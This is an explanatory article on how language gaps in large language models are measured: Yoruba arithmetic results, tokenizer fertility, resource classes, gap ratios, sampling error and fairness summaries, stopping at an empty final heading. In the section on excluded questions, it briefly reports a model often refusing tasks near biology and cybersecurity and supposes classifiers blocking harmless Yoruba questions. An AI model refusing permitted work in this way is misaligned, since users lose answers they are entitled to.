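# Performance gaps between languages in large language models: how they are measured and what the measures miss

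## How a language model is tested in several languages

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. These models work in dozens of languages, but seldom equally well. The language gap is the difference between a model's score in one language and its score in a reference language, usually English. Parity means equal scores on a stated measure. As of late 2026, the strongest models come close to parity in many languages on translated tests of knowledge, while older and smaller models score tens of points lower than they do in English. The size of the gap also depends on how the tester asks the questions.

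### One question in English and in Yoruba

MGSM tests language models on 250 school arithmetic problems, which exist in English and several other languages. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest at $2 each. The model must work out how much she earns a day, which is $18 for the nine remaining eggs. For *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) had professionals translate the set into more African languages, including Yoruba, which is spoken mainly in south-western Nigeria, Benin and Togo. For *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) then tested 12 models on 225 of the problems in nine languages.

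A program first joins a fixed instruction to the question. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the model was instructed in English, whatever the language of the question, to reason step by step in English and finish with the number alone. Only the question changes for the Yoruba run. The tokenizer, a separate program, cuts the whole text into short pieces called tokens, and the model produces its reply one token at a time. The scoring program then compares the final number with the correct answer, 18. A match counts as one and anything else as zero, however sensible the reasoning. The score is the percentage of matches.

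Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, solved 219 of 225 problems (97.3%) in English and 191 (84.9%) in Yoruba. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, solved 96.0% in English and 45.3% in Yoruba. A buyer who saw only the English scores would hardly be able to tell the two models apart. Across all 12 models, scores ranged from 76.0% to 98.7% in English and from 8.4% to 84.9% in Yoruba.

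A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a scoring rule. Because the questions stay the same, results from different models can be compared. But fixed questions may also have been in a model's training data, so Xu and colleagues also made five new versions of each problem with different numbers. On the new versions, the score of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 96.9% to 93.9% in English and from 77.3% to 66.4% in Yoruba, which widened the gap from about 20 points to more than 27. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by about 16 points in both languages, so its gap barely changed. A gap measured on one fixed set of numbers is therefore a rough estimate, and the error can differ between models.

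### What the tokenizer does to a sentence

The survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding, the simple counting procedure that produces most tokenizers. The procedure starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words from a language that is rare in that text stay split into several.

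The writing system also matters. A plain English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but with dots under some letters (ẹ, ọ, ṣ) and marks for its three tones. *YORC* (2023), a Yoruba reading test, explains that tone distinguishes one word from another. Each marked letter takes more bytes than a plain one, so the tokenizer must merge more bytes to form a whole word.

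The usual measure of this fragmentation is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. With one of OpenAI's tokenizers, *The African Language Tax* (2026) found a fertility of 1.22 for English, a median of 2.29 for the African languages in the study, and 10.87 for N'Ko, a West African language with its own script. Higher fertility raises users' costs, because providers charge by the token. Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese put no spaces between words, which leaves tokens per word undefined, so *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) counted tokens per character instead. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) gives 0.37 tokens per character for Thai with a recent Google tokenizer and 1.3 tokens per word for English with one from OpenAI, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Tokenizers have also changed since GPT-2's, from 2019, which used an average of 7.5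 tokens per Hindi word.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of digital text and many labelled datasets, in which people have marked the right answer for each item, while a low-resource language has little of either. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard way of grading languages by these resources in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*. They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues, used the number of Wikipedia pages as a proxy for unlabelled text, and sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes.

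| Class | Name | Data available in 2020 | Example | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | almost none | Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labelled data | Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a small set of labelled data | Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | a strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
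| 4 | Underdogs | much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | much of both | English | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Yoruba is in class 2. "Low-resource" has no agreed cutoff. Xu and colleagues apply the term to classes 1 and 2, while *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) extends it to class 3. The latter also considers web-crawl data a better guide to a language's resources, if the software has identified the language correctly. Some placements look odd; for example, *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) lists Slovene, the official language of an EU member state, in class 0. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) also counts poor and unrepresentative text as a second handicap of low-resource languages, after scarcity.

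The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of how much text it has on the web. In August 2026 the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* plotted speakers against web addresses for each language. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but a small share of the web. In the figures that Adelani and colleagues collected from one cleaned web corpus, English has about 32 times as many speakers as Yoruba (1,457 million against 46 million) but nearly 38,000 times as much text. Kinyarwanda, with 10 million speakers, has three times as much text as Yoruba.

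Part of the reason is that people often write in a different language from the one they speak at home. When Adelani and colleagues looked for school subjects to translate, they found that many in African countries are available only in English or French. English also had a long head start in a feedback loop that *Structural Silence* (2026) describes. More text on the web leads to better models, which attract users and investment, and these lead to further development.

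*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks and found that the mean score rose with each resource class, from 0.421 (out of 1) for class 1 to 0.696 for class 5. The class is a weaker guide to scores in a single language. Swahili and Yoruba are both in class 2, although Swahili has ten times as much web text. On the original arithmetic problems, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V3 scored 92.0% in Swahili, close to its 92.4% in Chinese, but 67.6% in Yoruba.

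### Choices that move the score

Most tests give the model an English instruction with a question in another language. Adelani and colleagues wrote five such instructions and reported each model's best result. On their multiple-choice knowledge questions, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, averaged 60.0% across the African languages with its best instruction and 54.8% over all five. For the two other models they checked, the choice of instruction made almost no difference. On a task drawn from XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o did best with an instruction that wrongly described the sentences as English.

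Giving the instruction in the speaker's own language may help. In *Challenging Multimodal LLMs with African Standardized Exams*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2025) found that most of the three models they tested did better on school-exam questions in Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa when the instruction was in the native language. Xu and colleagues told every model to reason in English because earlier studies had found that models reason better that way. Their Yoruba scores therefore don't show how well a model can explain its steps in Yoruba, which a pupil may want.

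Testers may also place a few solved examples before the test question. Adelani and colleagues used eight for arithmetic and five for other tasks, always in the language of the test. With examples, GPT-4o gained 6.3 points in arithmetic, while the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B scored lower. Gemma and Llama gained 4.9 and 7.0 points on the knowledge questions. They did not try English examples before Yoruba questions, so the effect of having examples cannot be separated from the effect of their language.

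Another option is to run the question through machine translation and let the model see only English. This is the translate-test method, and for the arithmetic problems Adelani and colleagues obtained these percentages:

| Model | Original English | Yoruba, asked directly | Yoruba, machine-translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 62.0 | 47.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 85.6 | 22.4 | 48.4 |
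| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.8 | 23.6 | 48.4 |

When the problems are given directly in Yoruba, GPT-4o scores some 40 points higher than the other two models. When they are translated into English first, all three models score within about a point of each other. The models solved around 85% of the same problems in the original English, so most of the drop from that score must come from translating the problems into Yoruba and back. The last column is closer to a test of the translation system (Meta's NLLB-200) than of the models. So translating first helps a model whose Yoruba is worse than the translator's and hurts one whose Yoruba is better. These models date from 2024, and the balance may have shifted since then as both language models and translation systems improved.

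The form of the answer may also affect the measured gap. On multiple-choice elementary mathematics, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, GPT-4o scored 88% in English and 80% in Yoruba, a gap of 8 points. On the free-answer arithmetic problems it scored 84% and 62%, a gap of 22 points. The questions on the two tests also differ, and Adelani and colleagues offer the answer options only as a possible explanation. They also had to score open-weight and closed models differently. For open-weight models, a program can read the probability that the model assigns to each option and take the highest. The companies behind the closed models did not reveal these probabilities, so the program had to find the chosen option in the written reply.

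### Parallel and locally written tests

The duck-egg problem belongs to a parallel test set, in which the items are translations of one another. Because every language gets the same questions, a difference in scores can come only from the translation or from how the model handles the language. This makes languages much easier to compare, but the questions can reflect the interests of the people who first wrote them. The knowledge questions in *IrokoBench* come from MMLU, a collection that students in the United States assembled. Adelani and colleagues kept five subjects, including geography and international law, which they judged culturally neutral and simple enough to translate. Even so, the test measures whether a Yoruba speaker can get the answers that an American student might want.

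A test can also be written locally instead of translated from English. *YORC* takes its passages and questions from Yoruba high-school exams, and Olufemi and colleagues used exam papers from the West African and Nigerian examination boards. These exams cover what schools expect Yoruba speakers to know, but they have no equivalent in English, so the natural comparison is with human scores. GPT-4o scored below 40% on the African-language exam papers, where people scored above 50%. Some of that gap may come from difficulty reading the questions, which the models received as images.

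Raw scores can mislead when the questions in two languages are similar but not equivalent. *Y-NQ* (2024), by Costa-jussà, Chen and colleagues, tests models on English and Yoruba questions about Wikipedia articles. The Yoruba articles are much shorter, which makes the answers easier to find. A model equally good at both languages should therefore score higher in Yoruba, and equal scores would conceal a gap. The models scored lower in Yoruba.

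### From transfer to prompting

From about 2018 to 2021, researchers measured the gap between languages by taking a model trained on unlabelled text in around a hundred languages, training it on one task with English examples, and testing it on the same task in other languages. Labelled data was scarce outside English, and this method needed only one round of training for all the languages. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *XTREME*, assembled nine such tasks in 40 languages and defined the transfer gap as the English score minus the average score in the other languages, so that zero meant perfect transfer. Over the sentence-classification and question-answering tasks, the gap averaged 21.1 points for mBERT, an early multilingual model, and 14.3 for XLM-R, which had learned from far more web text. Hu and colleagues warned against reading much into the gap on tasks whose test sets differed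 between languages. *XTREME-R* (2021) described the method in the same terms. Testers now usually prompt one general model in each language without further training. The gap therefore reflects everything the model learned in any language, rather than only how well a skill learned in English carries over, and companies do not disclose what their closed models learned.

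## Comparing one language with English: differences, ratios and error rates

Testing a model in English and in another language gives two scores. Researchers and companies combine them into a single measure of the gap in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two gaps appears larger. In the formulas below, E is the English score and L is the score in the other language, both as fractions (0.92 for 92%). The letter g is the share of questions that blind guessing gets right, which is 0.25 with four answer options and about zero when the model must write the answer.

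| Measure | Formula | Value at parity |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference | E − L | 0 |
| Score ratio | L / E | 1 |
| Error ratio | (1 − L) / (1 − E) | 1 |
| Chance-corrected ratio | (L − g) / (E − g) | 1 |

In the arithmetic tests by Xu and colleagues, the gap between English and Yoruba widened by two measures and narrowed by a third. When they changed the numbers in the problems, GPT-OSS 120B's errors per hundred rose from 3.1 to 6.1 in English and from 22.7 to 33.6 in Yoruba. The score difference grew, and the ratio of Yoruba to English scores fell from 80% to 71%, so the gap widened by both measures. But the ratio of Yoruba to English errors fell from 7.3 to 5.5, because errors nearly doubled in English and grew by only about half in Yoruba.

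Within one model on one test, the English score E is the same for every language, so all four formulas put the languages in the same order. The choice of formula matters when someone compares models, tests or years.

### Anthropic's table

*Multilingual support*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, reports scores as a percentage of the English score on Global-MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU knowledge questions. As of November 2026, it covers four models and 15 of the test's 42 languages. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest of the four, ranges from 99.8% in Spanish to 98.5% in Yoruba. Claude Haiku 5.5 ranges from 98.1% to 87.0%, with Yoruba again the lowest.

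The table sets every English score to 100% and omits the actual scores, so calculating the other measures requires an assumption. The figures below assume English scores of 92% for Fable 5.2 and 85% for Haiku 5.5.

| Yoruba compared with English | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score ratio (published) | 98.5% | 87.0% |
| English score (assumed) | 92% | 85% |
| Yoruba score | 90.6% | 74% |
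| Score difference | 1.4 points | 11 points |
| Errors per hundred, English | 8.0 | 15 |
| Errors per hundred, Yoruba | 9.4 | 26 |
| Error ratio | 1.17 | 1.74 |
| Chance-corrected ratio | 98% | 82% |

So a ratio of 98.5% means 17% more wrong answers in Yoruba than in English, and a ratio of 87.0% means 74% more.

The 92% figure for Fable 5.2 in English is probably too low. Claude Fable 5.1, a slightly older model, averaged 94.0% over all 42 languages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and it probably scored higher than that in English. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*, an independent index that includes a lighter version of the same test, gives Claude Opus 4.6, an even older model, a score of 95 in English. If Fable 5.2 also scores 95% in English, its ratio of 98.5% means 6.4 errors per hundred in Yoruba against 5.0 in English, or 28.5% more.

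The proportional increase in errors over English equals the shortfall in the ratio (here 1.5%) multiplied by E / (1 − E), the number of right answers for each wrong one in English. This is 11.5 when English accuracy is 92% and 19 when it is 95%, so the same ratio means a larger proportional increase in errors when a model's English is better. In the arithmetic tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same Yoruba ratio as Haiku 5.5, 87%, but it failed nearly six times as many problems in Yoruba as in English (34 of 225, compared with 6).

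Two other features of the table probably make the models look better. Anthropic ran them at their maximum effort setting, where they reason longest before answering, and many users will choose a cheaper setting. The table also leaves out Igbo and Chichewa, which the system card lists with Yoruba as low-resource languages.

### When to use which measure

The score difference is the easiest to interpret. It gives the number of extra wrong answers a user can expect per hundred questions, and it's the same size whether one counts right or wrong answers. But it doesn't reflect how high the scores are. A drop from 99% to 94% multiplies the errors by six, while a user would hardly notice a drop from 55% to 50%.

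The score ratio is useful for comparing how evenly models of different strength serve their users. *MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, found GPT-4o strong in all of them, but its scores in Tagalog, Burmese, Chinese and German were notably lower than its English score, even though Chinese and German have plenty of text. However, a model can get a high ratio by being poor in English. A model that scores 50% in both English and Yoruba has a perfect ratio, but a Yoruba speaker would be better off with Haiku 5.5. Someone choosing a model for Yoruba needs the Yoruba score itself, which Anthropic's table does not give. The ratio also treats English as the maximum, although *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) lists studies in which models scored higher in other languages.

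The error ratio is the right measure when each wrong answer could do harm, as with questions about medicines, or makes work for somebody who has to find and correct it. It's unreliable when the model makes few errors in English. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had missed eight English problems instead of six, its error ratio would have been 4.3 instead of 5.7.

Chance correction matters for multiple-choice tests with low scores. The formula assumes that a model answers a fraction k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random for the rest. With four options, its score is then k + (1 − k) × 0.25, so k is (score − 0.25) / 0.75. Under the assumed English score, k for Haiku 5.5 is 80% in English and about 65% in Yoruba, which gives the corrected ratio of about 82%.

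With weaker models the correction is much larger. In the version of the table that Anthropic had online in October 2025, Claude Haiku 3.5 had a Yoruba ratio of 46.1%, which sounds like almost half of its English ability. If it scored 75% in English, it scored 34.6% in Yoruba, not far above the 25% that blind guessing would earn. The corrected ratio is 19%. A model that knew no Yoruba at all would still have had an uncorrected ratio of 33%. (The highest Yoruba ratio in the same version was 78.9%, for Claude Opus 4. That version used a different translation of MMLU, so the rise to 98.5% for Fable 5.2 may owe something to the test.)

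Guessing leaves the error ratio unchanged, because it makes the same share of unknown answers correct in both languages. It also explains little of why Adelani and colleagues found a Yoruba gap for GPT-4o of 8 points on multiple-choice mathematics but 22 on arithmetic without answer options. Correcting for guessing raises the 8 points to 10.7, still only about half of 22. However, real models don't guess blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the formula counts part of that success as knowledge.

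### Questions left out of the score

Anthropic's scores exclude questions that went unanswered or were blocked by its safety classifiers, which are separate programs that stop requests that look dangerous. Each score in the table is missing at most 1.7% of the questions, a limit slightly larger than Fable 5.2's 1.5% shortfall in Yoruba.

The missing questions could change the 1.4-point gap between English and Yoruba. Suppose that the full 1.7% is missing in both languages and that English scores 92% on the remaining questions. If the model would have answered every missing Yoruba question correctly and every missing English question wrongly, Yoruba would be 0.3 points ahead. In the opposite case, English would be 3.1 points ahead. Both extremes are very unlikely, but ruling them out requires information that the table doesn't give: how many questions are missing in each language, whether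 they are the same ones, and how many the classifiers blocked.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that, in tests, the predecessor model often refused tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. Excluding refused questions hardly affects the gap between languages if the classifiers block the same questions about viruses in every language. But if they block harmless questions more often in Yoruba, or if the model more often fails to finish its answers in Yoruba, excluding these cases hides failures that Yoruba speakers would encounter.

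A blocked question should count as wrong if the score is meant to estimate what the user gets, and be left out if it is meant to estimate what the model knows. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when a second model answered the questions it had refused, and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. On Toolathlon, a test of office and web tasks, Anthropic obtained scores for two of its models about three points above those on the public leaderboard, which had counted the 2% to 3% of runs that produced no output as failures.

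Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports such cases well. On a chemistry test, the model ran out of time on 10 of 1,260 attempts. The company excluded these attempts and stated that they could change the score by at most 0.6 points. A similar note for each language would remove most of the doubt about the Yoruba figure.

### Sampling noise

A test contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and another set of the same difficulty would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a very large supply. When each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to this sampling, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. With 250 questions and a score of 90%, this is √(0.09/250) = 0.019, or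 1.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, here from about 86% to 94%.

Comparing several languages makes the problem worse, because people look at the highest and lowest scores. MGSM originally had eleven languages, including English. If a model had a true score of 90% in all of them, and the errors in the eleven scores were independent, its best and worst scores would still differ by about 6 points on average (3.17 standard errors, the expected range of eleven random draws). A reader could easily mistake that difference for a real gap between languages.

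The errors are not independent, because every language gets the same 250 problems. Ten translations of one problem provide less information about a model than ten separate problems would, so an average over languages is less certain than the number of questions suggests. Miller treated MGSM as 2,500 questions in 250 groups of ten and, using results from Anthropic's models, calculated a standard error of 1.62 points for the average, compared with 0.86 when the groups were ignored. But a difference between two languages is more certain than it would be with independent errors, because a set of problems that happens to be easy is easy in both. Miller's two figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between a model's results on the same problem in different languages. If that correlation also held at a score of 90%, the expected range over eleven languages would be about 5 points instead of 6.

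A paired comparison subtracts the scores question by question before calculating the standard error. Miller describes the method for two models, but the arithmetic is the same for one model in two languages. In an invented example, a model solves 230 of 250 problems in English and 220 in Swahili, a gap of 4 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% interval from −1.2 to 9.2, which includes zero. But if the model solved 216 problems in both languages, 14 only in English and 4 only in Swahili, only the 18 problems with different results contribute to the difference. The standard error falls to 1.7 points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 7.3, so the gap is probably real. Readers can't do this calculation from the two published percentages alone.

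A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these statistics, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that on a coding test with 164 tasks, averaging before pairing lowered the standard error from 4 points to between 1 and 2. That study compared models, and the reduction may differ when comparing languages.

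Some of the gaps in the arithmetic tests are far too large to be noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap between English and Yoruba is 12.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 points even without pairing. DeepSeek V3's scores in Chinese and Swahili differ by only one problem out of 225. Anthropic's table uses MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. If the company used all of them, the difference between two languages has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so Fable 5.2's Yoruba gap of 1.4 points is clearly more than sampling noise, and the excluded questions are the larger source of uncertainty. The differences between Arabic (99.6%), German (99.5%) and Hindi (99.4%) are too small to rank these languages reliably.

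Most published scores still come without a standard error, and the standard errors that are published may understate the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the correct confidence interval would be twice as wide as the published one.

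### Ceiling effects

Adding questions reduces the noise, but it won't reveal a gap between languages if the questions are too easy. Suppose a model can solve problems up to difficulty 10 in English and 8 in Yoruba, but the hardest problem in the test has difficulty 7. The model will score close to 100% in both languages, and all four measures will show near-parity.

Faulty questions can produce a ceiling below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 4 in every 100 questions, a perfect model scores about 96%. These faults also make the relative difference in errors between languages look smaller. Of the 8.0 errors in English and 9.4 in Yoruba assumed for Fable 5.2, 4 in each language would then come from the answer key. The remaining errors, 4.0 and 5.4, differ by 35% instead of 17%. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the table how close the model is to such a ceiling, but the scores have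 begun to move closer together. Anthropic reports averages over all 42 languages of 92.5% for Claude Opus 5, 93.6% for Fable 5 and 94.0% for Fable 5.1.

Translation errors may limit the highest achievable score by a different amount in each language, so a test can show a gap that the model doesn't have. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), leading models scored in the high nineties in English but lost far more in French than one would expect for a high-resource language, 15.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.6% for GPT-5. Some of the French losses were larger than those in Swahili or Telugu. The paper attributes such skewed results to translation errors and details of the scoring. Once these are corrected, models that solve a test almost perfectly in English may score near 100% in every language. The test can then no longer show a gap, and harder questions are needed to find out whether one remains.

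## Summarising many languages in one number, and the idea of fairness in each summary

A table like Anthropic's gives one figure per language, but people who compare models usually want one figure per model. Researchers have several ways to calculate that figure, and these can rank two models differently because each is based on a different idea of what it means to serve many languages fairly.

Suppose that two models take the same test in four languages, with these invented scores in per cent:

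| | English | Spanish | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 88 | 80 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 59 | 57 | 55 |

Model A scores higher than model B in every language, but B ranks higher on three of the seven summaries below. In the formulas, xᵢ is the score in language i, n the number of languages, x̄ the mean score, σ the standard deviation and pᵢ the number of speakers.

| Summary | Formula | Model A | Model B | Idea of fairness |
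|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | x̄ = Σxᵢ / n | 79.5 | 57.8 | total benefit |
| Demand-weighted score (here τ = 1) | Σdᵢxᵢ, where dᵢ = pᵢ^τ / Σpⱼ^τ | 88.3 | 59.5 | total benefit |
| Range | highest xᵢ − lowest xᵢ | 30 | 5 | equality |
| Coefficient of variation | σ / x̄ | 0.15 | 0.03 | equality |
| Gini coefficient (G) | sum of all differences between xᵢ and xⱼ, ignoring signs, / (2n²x̄) | 0.077 | 0.018 | equality |
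| Worst-language score | lowest xᵢ | 60 | 55 | priority to the worst-served |
| Sen's measure | x̄(1 − G) | 73.4 | 56.7 | total benefit and equality |

Lower is better for the three measures of equality, and higher is better for the others. (Some further indices, such as the performance realisation ratio, require a statistical model of the scores.)

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, requires the most calculation. Model A's four languages form six pairs, whose scores differ by 2, 10, 30, 8, 28 and 20 points, for a total of 98. The formula counts each pair twice, which makes 196. Dividing this by 2 × 4² × 79.5, where 4 is the number of languages and 79.5 is the mean score, gives 0.077. Equal scores would give 0. The maximum for n languages is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 for four languages and comes close to 1 only when there are many.

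### Total benefit: the mean and the demand-weighted score

The mean counts a point gained in one language the same as a point gained in any other. In moral philosophy this is the utilitarian rule, which favours the largest total benefit however it is spread. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) looked at how researchers choose between models when none is best in every language. Researchers usually compare the plain averages, and Choudhury and Deshpande found no paper that justified using them.

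A plain average gives Yoruba the same weight as English, although English has about 30 times as many speakers. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) proposes a weighted average that lets its user choose how much the number of speakers counts. It divides the score in each language by the best possible score on the task to get the language's utility, multiplies each utility by the language's share of the world's demand, and adds up the products. The exponent τ (tau) controls the shares. At τ = 0 every language has the same share, and at τ = 1 each language's share is proportional to its number of speakers.

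The example assumes 1,450 million speakers of English, 550 million of Spanish, 100 million of Swahili and 50 million of Yoruba. Model A's average rises from 79.5 at τ = 0 to 84.5 at τ = 0.4 and 88.3 at τ = 1. At τ = 1, Yoruba has only 2.3% of the weight, so the average would fall by just 1.4 points if model A got every Yoruba question wrong. A developer trying to raise this average would gain as much from one more point in English as from 29 more in Yoruba.

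The exponent also changes which languages systems should improve on first. Blasi and colleagues looked for the improvements that would add most to the global score. Weighting by number of speakers put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish first, which existing systems already served well. A balance between speakers and languages favoured large but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and weighting all languages equally favoured very small ones such as Itelmen, North Sami and Warlpiri. Research followed none of these priorities, and the wealth of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did.

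*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) applied the same formula to the best systems submitted to a public leaderboard. For named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in a text, the global score was 0.4489 when languages were weighted by their number of speakers and 0.0067 when all languages were weighted equally. The systems covered 60 of 6,671 languages, and these 60 were the first languages of 59% of the world's people. Dividing the first score by the share of people covered, and the second by the share of languages covered, gives about 0.75 in both cases. So the systems did about as well in small covered languages as in large ones, and the difference between the two scores comes almost entirely from the missing languages.

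Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that utility is a simplification, since equal scores may not benefit all users equally and the benefit may not rise in proportion to the score. For example, a model that gets 60% of medical questions right may be much less than two thirds as useful as one that gets 90% right, because nobody can rely on its answers. If so, model A's mean of 79.5 overstates how much its Yoruba users benefit.

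### Equality: the range, the coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient

An average can rise even if a model improves only in the languages where it was already good. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, therefore proposed publishing the Gini coefficient next to the speaker-weighted score. They rejected the range and the standard deviation because both depend on the scale of the scores, have no upper limit and are sensitive to outliers. The lack of an upper limit hardly matters for percentages, where the range cannot exceed 100. More seriously, the range ignores every language between the best and the worst. If model A's Swahili score fell from 80 to 61, its range would still be 30, but its Gini coefficient would rise from 0.077 to 0.098.

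The coefficient of variation uses all the scores and does not depend on their scale. To choose between such measures, Khanuja and colleagues used a list of six properties that mathematicians had drawn up for measures of inequality. Of the measures they compared, only the Gini coefficient has all six. The table applies these properties to model A, whose Gini coefficient starts at 0.077.

| Property | Change to model A | New Gini coefficient |
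|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | English loses 5 points and Yoruba gains 5 | 0.058 |
| Scale invariance | every score halves | 0.077 |
| Rising Tide | every score rises by 5 points | 0.072 |
| Cloning | every language appears twice | 0.077 |
| Bill Gates | one score grows without limit | approaches 0.75, the maximum |
| Babies | a fifth language joins with a score of 0 | 0.262 |

Scale invariance makes sense for incomes, because inequality should be the same in dollars and in cents. It is harder to defend for test scores. If a model answered half as many questions correctly in every language, it would be much worse, but its Gini coefficient would not change.

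The result also depends on what the tester counts. Counting model A's wrong answers instead of its right ones gives four figures of 10, 12, 20 and 40, and raises the Gini coefficient from 0.077 to 0.30. Guessing lowers the coefficient because it lifts low scores more than high ones. Correcting for it on a test with four answer options raises A's coefficient to 0.112 and B's to 0.032.

A weak model can look more equal across languages than a stronger one. On the knowledge and comprehension tests of Uppadhyay and colleagues, the open-weight model Sarvam-30B had a mean score of 0.354 and Qwen3.5-4B had 0.525, yet Sarvam had the lower Gini coefficient (0.110 against 0.118) and the lower coefficient of variation (0.153 against 0.197). Most of these tests were multiple-choice, so much of Sarvam's score could have come from guessing, and correcting for that would probably make Sarvam look less equal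 than Qwen3.5-4B. The model with the highest mean, Qwen3.5-122B (0.741), also had the lowest Gini coefficient (0.064).

Some researchers define fairness solely as equal performance across languages. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance between languages in a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. If the same rule were applied to test scores, neither A nor B would be fair, but a model that scored 20% in every language would be perfectly fair. The paper takes the term "linguistic fairness" from Choudhury and Deshpande, who consider equal accuracy a good long-term goal but warn that requiring it now may lead people to choose a worse model.

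### Priority: the worst-language score

Choudhury and Deshpande prefer the model whose lowest score is highest. They base this rule on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that inequalities in a society should benefit its least fortunate group. In the example, the rule selects model A, whose lowest score is 60, over a model whose lowest score is 55.

Maximising the lowest score is the only rule that satisfies two principles, together with some technical conditions. The first principle is that a model at least as good in every language is better. The second is that when two models differ in only two languages, and one model's pair of scores lies inside the other's, the model with the narrower pair is better. For example, a model that scores 61 in Yoruba and 75 in English ranks above one that scores 60 and 90.

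Their second argument will appeal more to people who care only about total benefit. The right weights for an average are often unknown, because a model's users may change after its release. Model A's weighted average could be anywhere from 60, if everyone uses Yoruba, to 90, if everyone uses English. Choosing the model with the highest worst-language score therefore gives the highest average that can be guaranteed for any mix of users.

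The choice between ranking models by their average score and by their worst-language score can matter a lot. In the *XTREME* results on part-of-speech tagging, in which a model labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, XLM-R had a slightly higher average than Google's MMTE, 72.6 to 72.3. But XLM-R scored only 15.9 in its worst language, which is close to useless, while MMTE scored 43.1 in its worst. In many other cases the two rules agree. On a different collection of nine tasks, a model called Unicoder had the highest average on seven and the highest worst-language score on seven.

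Choudhury and Deshpande also looked at a transfer experiment that varied the language of the training examples, which is usually English. Spanish, Greek and Turkish were the best training languages by average score, but Swahili was the best by worst-language score. Swahili itself had the lowest score after training on most other languages.

However, the rule gives absolute priority to the worst-served language. It ranks a model that scores 75 in English and 61 in Yoruba above one that scores 90 and 60, so a gain of one point outweighs a loss of fifteen. For named entity recognition in *XTREME*, it would select MMTE, which averages 58.3 and has a lowest score of 3.9, over XLM-R, which averages 65.4 and has a lowest score of 1.3. Speakers of the worst-served language could not use either model, and scores in the other languages would be about seven points lower on average.

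The lowest score is also unreliable because it comes from a single language. With MGSM's eleven original languages, sampling noise alone could pull it about three points below the model's true level. One badly translated test can also determine a model's result. Choudhury and Deshpande therefore advise checking languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any of these rules, and leaving out those whose tests are unreliable.

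### The levelling-down objection

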